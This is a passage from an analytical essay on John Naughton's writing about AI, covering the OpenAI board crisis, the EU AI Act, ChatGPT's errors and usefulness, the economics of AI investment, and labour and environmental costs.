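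Another of his recommendations could count against him. In May 2023 he praised an essay by the philosopher Kathleen Dean Moore about the derailment in Ohio of a train carrying vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. Politicians asked how to make railways safer, but Moore thought this was a red herring and asked why anybody allowed the industry to make 7.2 million tonnes of the chemical a year. Someone who worries about extinction could say that rules on biased hiring software are like rules on railway safety, and that the important question is whether companies should be making powerful AI at all.

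### Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Naughton's article about it appeared that Sunday, when he said nobody seemed to know anything. He suggested looking at the company's history instead, because it would be hard to design an ownership structure with more conflicts of interest than OpenAI's "byzantine arrangements".

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment. The first investors could make up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft committed about $13bn but had no seat on the board. The non-profit's directors controlled the company and owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, so they could legally dismiss the chief executive even if investors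 lost a fortune.

OpenAI's board had six directors: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders. Sutskever and the outsiders removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to join them. Many of these employees owned stakes in OpenAI and expected to sell some at a price that valued the company at about $86bn. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

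The following Friday Naughton decided that he had got "to the heart of the matter". He comments on the page *Wednesday 6 December, 2023* that when ethical concerns conflict with the profit motive in "neoliberal capitalism", profit "always wins". The crisis does show that the board's legal power was of little use, because the directors could dismiss Altman but could not stop Microsoft from hiring the people who made the company valuable.

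It is less clear that the directors were defending ethics against profit. Their public complaint was about Altman's honesty with them. A law firm that the new board hired to investigate concluded in 2024 that trust had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. In any event, one case can't support "always". Naughton could, however, point to October 2025, when OpenAI abolished the cap on investors' profits and gave them ordinary shares, while the non-profit kept the right to appoint the directors and a stake of about 26%.

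In the same edition of the blog, Naughton recommended a conversation between the journalist Helen Lewis and the political theorist David Runciman. Lewis asks what OpenAI would be worth without Altman. Runciman answers that a brilliant man on his own takes over only his shed, and that the corporate structure around him takes over the world. This is close to Naughton's view, but OpenAI is an odd example of it, because the employees sided with Altman even though the corporate structure favoured the board.

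### The European law

Naughton's column of 3 December 2023, "Europe's AI crackdown bends to tech lobbying", came out three days before negotiators from the EU's parliament, member states and commission met to settle the text of its AI law. The dispute was about general-purpose models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, which can do many different tasks. Naughton estimated that only about 20 firms in the world could afford to build them. He wrote that these firms had "money to burn", and added in the blog that they also had money to spend on lobbying.

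Some of the lobbying was European. In November, France, Germany and Italy had proposed that makers of these models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, and France had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. So the law was in danger partly because governments wanted their own firms to join the 20.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept binding rules. Every company that offers a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Heavier duties apply to models that could cause large-scale harm, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their makers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The parliament's draft of June 2023 had asked the makers of all general-purpose models to identify and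 reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. Naughton's headline is therefore about half right, because the final law is narrower than that draft but much stricter than the three governments wanted.

The law also gives the distraction argument little support. Its preamble includes both harmful bias and loss of human control among the large-scale risks these companies have to consider, and separate chapters regulate AI in hiring, lending and policing.

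The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, examine a model, restrict its sale or order the company to withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Because the Commission enforces these rules itself, companies headquartered in Dublin do not answer to an Irish regulator for them.

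## Chatbots and hype: the columns on ChatGPT and after

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. Naughton's column about it, "I wrote this column myself, but how long before a chatbot could…", appeared on 11 December, a week after the one on longtermism. He explained that anyone with a free account could give the program a task in plain English. He had asked it whether Donald Trump was really a narcissist. ChatGPT replied that there was "widespread speculation and debate" among mental health professionals, some of whom thought Trump's behaviour matched the diagnosis while others preferred a different explanation. Naughton found this grammatical but "not exactly profound". He worried more about its authoritative tone, because he thought people might believe misinformation in that style more readily than "the usual guff".

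He had posted a good example two days earlier, on the page *Tuesday 13 December, 2022*. The daughter of Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, was doing her politics homework and wanted to know whether Thomas Hobbes believed in the separation of powers. ChatGPT answered that he did, and said he wanted different branches of government to make, enforce and interpret the laws. Hobbes actually wanted to give a monarch absolute power, and it was John Locke who argued for dividing it. Naughton called the answer "confident-sounding baloney". Thompson guessed that homework assignments all over the internet mention Hobbes and Locke together, so a program that learns which words tend to occur together can easily attribute one man's ideas to the other.

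The day after the column, Naughton recommended "AI's Jurassic Park moment", an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that describes such systems as "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". He called the essay important and, in the same entry, complained that people were making "foolish inferences" about what ChatGPT could do. These opinions are compatible because Marcus's argument doesn't depend on the systems being clever. He feared systems that make things up, cost almost nothing to run, and can be automated by anyone to produce misinformation in huge quantities.

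People who call AI "hype" may mean that the systems can do little, that investors will not get their money back, or that the harm falls on other people. Naughton makes all three complaints in his columns, and any of them can be true without the others. For example, early investors can profit from a useless product, and a very useful product can still lose money and cause pollution.

### What chatbots can do

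Naughton always thought ChatGPT had some use. In *Thursday 29 December, 2022*, Naughton (2022) compared its arrival to that of Mosaic, the browser that in 1993 showed non-technical people what the internet was for, and called it the first "killer-app" of generative AI. But the next day he wrote that the new tools were intelligent only in "an extremely limited, focussed sense".

A week later, on the page *Friday 6 January, 2023*, Naughton (2023) recommended an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. They still expected it to be very useful when the user can easily check the answer (as in finding errors in a program), when truth doesn't matter (as in writing fiction), and when the training data contain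 a reliable guide to the right answer (as in translation). The Hobbes question fits none of these cases, and a pupil who knew enough to catch the mistake would not have needed to ask it.

The column of 5 February 2023 had a much less friendly headline, "ChatGPT isn't a great leap forward, it's an expensive deal with the devil". In *Monday 6 February, 2023*, Naughton (2023) asked readers to excuse the headline as hyperbolic and noted that he hadn't written it. He opened the column by comparing the excitement about ChatGPT to the reception of Eliza, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT unveiled in 1966. Eliza followed a script to imitate a psychotherapist, and Weizenbaum meant it to show that conversations between people and computers were bound to be superficial.

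Naughton returned to Eliza on 5 March, in "Misplaced fears of an 'evil' ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done". He conceded that people had a better excuse for treating ChatGPT as human, since it could apparently respond intelligently, but he still thought doing so was "daft". He thought calling such programs intelligent required "a pretty impoverished conception of intelligence". Two days later, on the page *Users, advertisers*, Naughton (2023) called the belief that more and more powerful machine learning would eventually produce superintelligent machines "baloney". That Friday he welcomed an article in which the linguist Noam Chomsky and his colleagues attributed "ineradicable defects" to programs like ChatGPT. Naughton had just spent two days watching his three-year-old grand-niece learn to talk, and wrote that she already knew more about the world "than any number of neural networks".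 A child does learn to talk from far fewer words than a chatbot needs, but that difference in how they learn doesn't limit what a chatbot can eventually do.

The comparison with Eliza works better as a warning about users than as a description of the machine. 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026) that 33% of the 15- to 22-year-olds in a Gallup study had used AI as a companion. The study covered more than 16,000 people in 16 countries.

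By the spring Naughton had become more impressed, at least by what chatbots could do for programmers. On 30 March he recommended a post by the engineer Steve Yegge, who thought something "legendary and historic" was happening in software engineering. Naughton called the post very perceptive and praised its example of ChatGPT turning a sloppy description into working code. His column of 2 April, "Programmers, beware: ChatGPT has ruined your magic trick", recalls a 1990 interview with Steve Jobs. As a boy, Jobs had read that the condor travels more efficiently than any other animal. Humans come about a third of the way down the list, but a human on a bicycle easily beats the condor. Jobs thought of the computer as a bicycle for the mind. Naughton added that ChatGPT was "a mighty powerful bicycle".

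Two days later, in *Tuesday 4 April, 2023*, Naughton (2023) described asking ChatGPT for Virginia Woolf's diary entry for 19 March 1926, a day on which she wrote nothing. The result read like the work of "an earnest teenager". It was full of birdsong and gratitude, and it identified Vanessa as her sister and Clive as Vanessa's husband, which Woolf would hardly have needed to explain in her own diary. Naughton concluded that ChatGPT was good at some things and "crassly inadequate at others". He also concluded that its training data had not included the diaries, but this does not follow, because a model can be trained on a text and still imitate it poorly.

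By the end of 2026, "extremely limited" no longer described what these systems could do. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that in November a research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that a month earlier, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites.

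Narayanan and Kapoor's point about checking helps explain where it failed first. Software can check a mathematical proof line by line, a programmer can run a program, and a laboratory can test results in biology. About 11% of the proteins that OpenAI's models designed bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). The low success rate matters less because the laboratory can discard the other 89%.

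Voters can't do that with bad advice. Before the American elections of November 2026, a non-profit asked seven chatbots about the practicalities of voting, and 14% of the answers they gave in October were wrong or out of date. NPR (November 2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that the figure for ChatGPT was one in ten. So Naughton's first worry, that chatbots make errors in an authoritative style, still applies, even though he no longer has a low opinion of the technology.

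It is undecided whether machine learning will lead to superintelligence, and by December 2023 Naughton was describing his doubts as just an opinion. They get some support from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anyone who expected progress to come simply from building bigger versions of the same systems was therefore wrong. But the improved systems still depend on machine learning, which Naughton doubted would be enough.

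He also seems to have revised his opinion of AI pictures. In December 2022 he gave the painter Paul Delaroche, who supposedly declared painting dead when he saw an early photograph, as an example of someone who had exaggerated the effects of a new technology. In a November 2025 entry on the page *Monday 1 December, 2025*, he described asking Google's Gemini for a photorealistic image of a man in a business suit climbing the Eiffel Tower. It produced one in a few seconds, and he toyed with a slogan of his own, "After computation, photography is dead!"

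### Whether the investment will pay

Naughton wrote at least two columns about AI and money in April 2024, and introduces both on the page *Friday 26 April, 2024*. "From boom to bust, the AI bubble is only heading in one direction" appeared on 14 April. A reader of his column on the chip-maker Nvidia had asked whether there was an AI bubble and how anyone would know. Naughton put the question to an AI, which pointed him to Investopedia, a financial reference site that he noted was written by humans. Investopedia lists five stages of a bubble: displacement (something new catches investors' attention), boom, euphoria, profit-taking and panic. Naughton wrote that ChatGPT had caused the displacement ("it was ChatGPT wot dunnit").

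The headline of his column a week later began "The big tech firms want an AI monopoly" and suggested that Britain's competition regulator might restrain them. The column opens with the investor Peter Thiel's remark that monopoly is "the condition of every successful business". Naughton thought each technology giant was anxious to get a monopoly in AI before the others did. Venture capital firms, until recently the main source of money for AI start-ups, provided only $9bn of the $27bn invested in them in 2023. Amazon, for example, had put $4bn into Anthropic.

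The fears in the two columns, of monopoly and of a bubble, are hard to reconcile. A monopoly could charge enough to repay its investors, so the boom might not end in a bust. If several companies compete, they have to keep their prices down, and investors may lose money on a product that everybody uses. Competition has survived so far, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all selling leading models and Chinese companies giving away models that are only months behind. This counts against the fear of monopoly but makes the fear of a bubble more reasonable.

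Customers have nevertheless arrived in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17bn, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). It made an operating loss of $567m, so it spent about $1.03 for every dollar it earned. OpenAI reportedly took in $10bn and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web, November 2026), so it spent more than $2 for every dollar it earned.

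Anthropic has also committed to about $895bn of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, or less than three if revenue grew fivefold. The investment therefore depends on growth, which has slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% over the previous quarter, after rising by 144% the quarter before. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although the company says it is growing rapidly.

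Growth also depends on whether customers get their money's worth. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (August 2026) found that 37% of companies in its survey reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This is a crude measure, because the effect could be growing at those companies while the share stays the same. Still, it suggests that most companies are either not using AI much or not yet making money from it. According to census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), only a quarter of American businesses use AI, which an optimist can take as room for growth.

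Naughton's prediction that the bubble will burst is therefore still unsettled. Two and a half years after the column, companies can still commit hundreds of billions of dollars, which suggests there is no panic, but the headline gave no date for the bust, so it can't be wrong yet. A bust would not prove that the technology was worthless, either, since British trains kept running after many people lost money on railway shares bought in the 1840s.

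### Who bears the costs

According to the subheading of the March 2023 column, readers should worry about "corporate grabs and environmental damage" rather than evil chatbots. Naughton reposted the column the next day under a different title, a question about who or what would really benefit from generative AI and who or what would not.

He had already drawn attention to workers in Kenya who did badly out of it. *Wednesday 1 February, 2023* (Naughton, 2023) recommended a Time magazine investigation into how OpenAI made ChatGPT less toxic. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to the outsourcing firm Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled them to train a program to recognise abuse. Some passages graphically described murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

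Generative AI also creates problems for readers. In the same month Naughton recommended an essay by Hollis Robbins, a dean of humanities, who predicted that important people would soon need to hire secretaries again to sort through a flood of AI-written messages, many of them incorrect. Writing with AI saves the sender time but gives the recipient more to sort through. In *Wednesday 19 April, 2023*, Naughton (2023) praised a similar warning by the journalist Charles Arthur about addictive AI-made content, and compared societies enjoying generative AI to "cheerful imbeciles".

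The environmental complaint is harder to assess, because people have wrongly predicted how much electricity computers would use before. Mytton, in *Expect more overestimates of AI energy consumption*, recalls a 2015 paper that predicted data centres would use 1,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020. They used 200 to 220. He warns against extrapolating from the little data that companies publish, though he accepts that AI uses a lot of energy. Google has attributed about 15% of its annual consumption to machine learning. Xing and Monck (2023), in *AI emissions are fueling a new doomerism*, also thought the alarm was excessive.

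But greater efficiency doesn't guarantee lower consumption. If each task takes half as much electricity and people run four times as many tasks, the total doubles. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly twice Mytton's figure for 2020. The predicted growth has begun, although the prediction for 2020 was far too high.

A worldwide total also doesn't show who bears the burden, and on this point Naughton's complaint has held up well. People who live near a data centre may get higher electricity bills, while its customers can be anywhere. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. The votes are evidence of how people judge the trade-off, not of how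 much damage data centres do, and some of those who voted against them probably use chatbots themselves. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.
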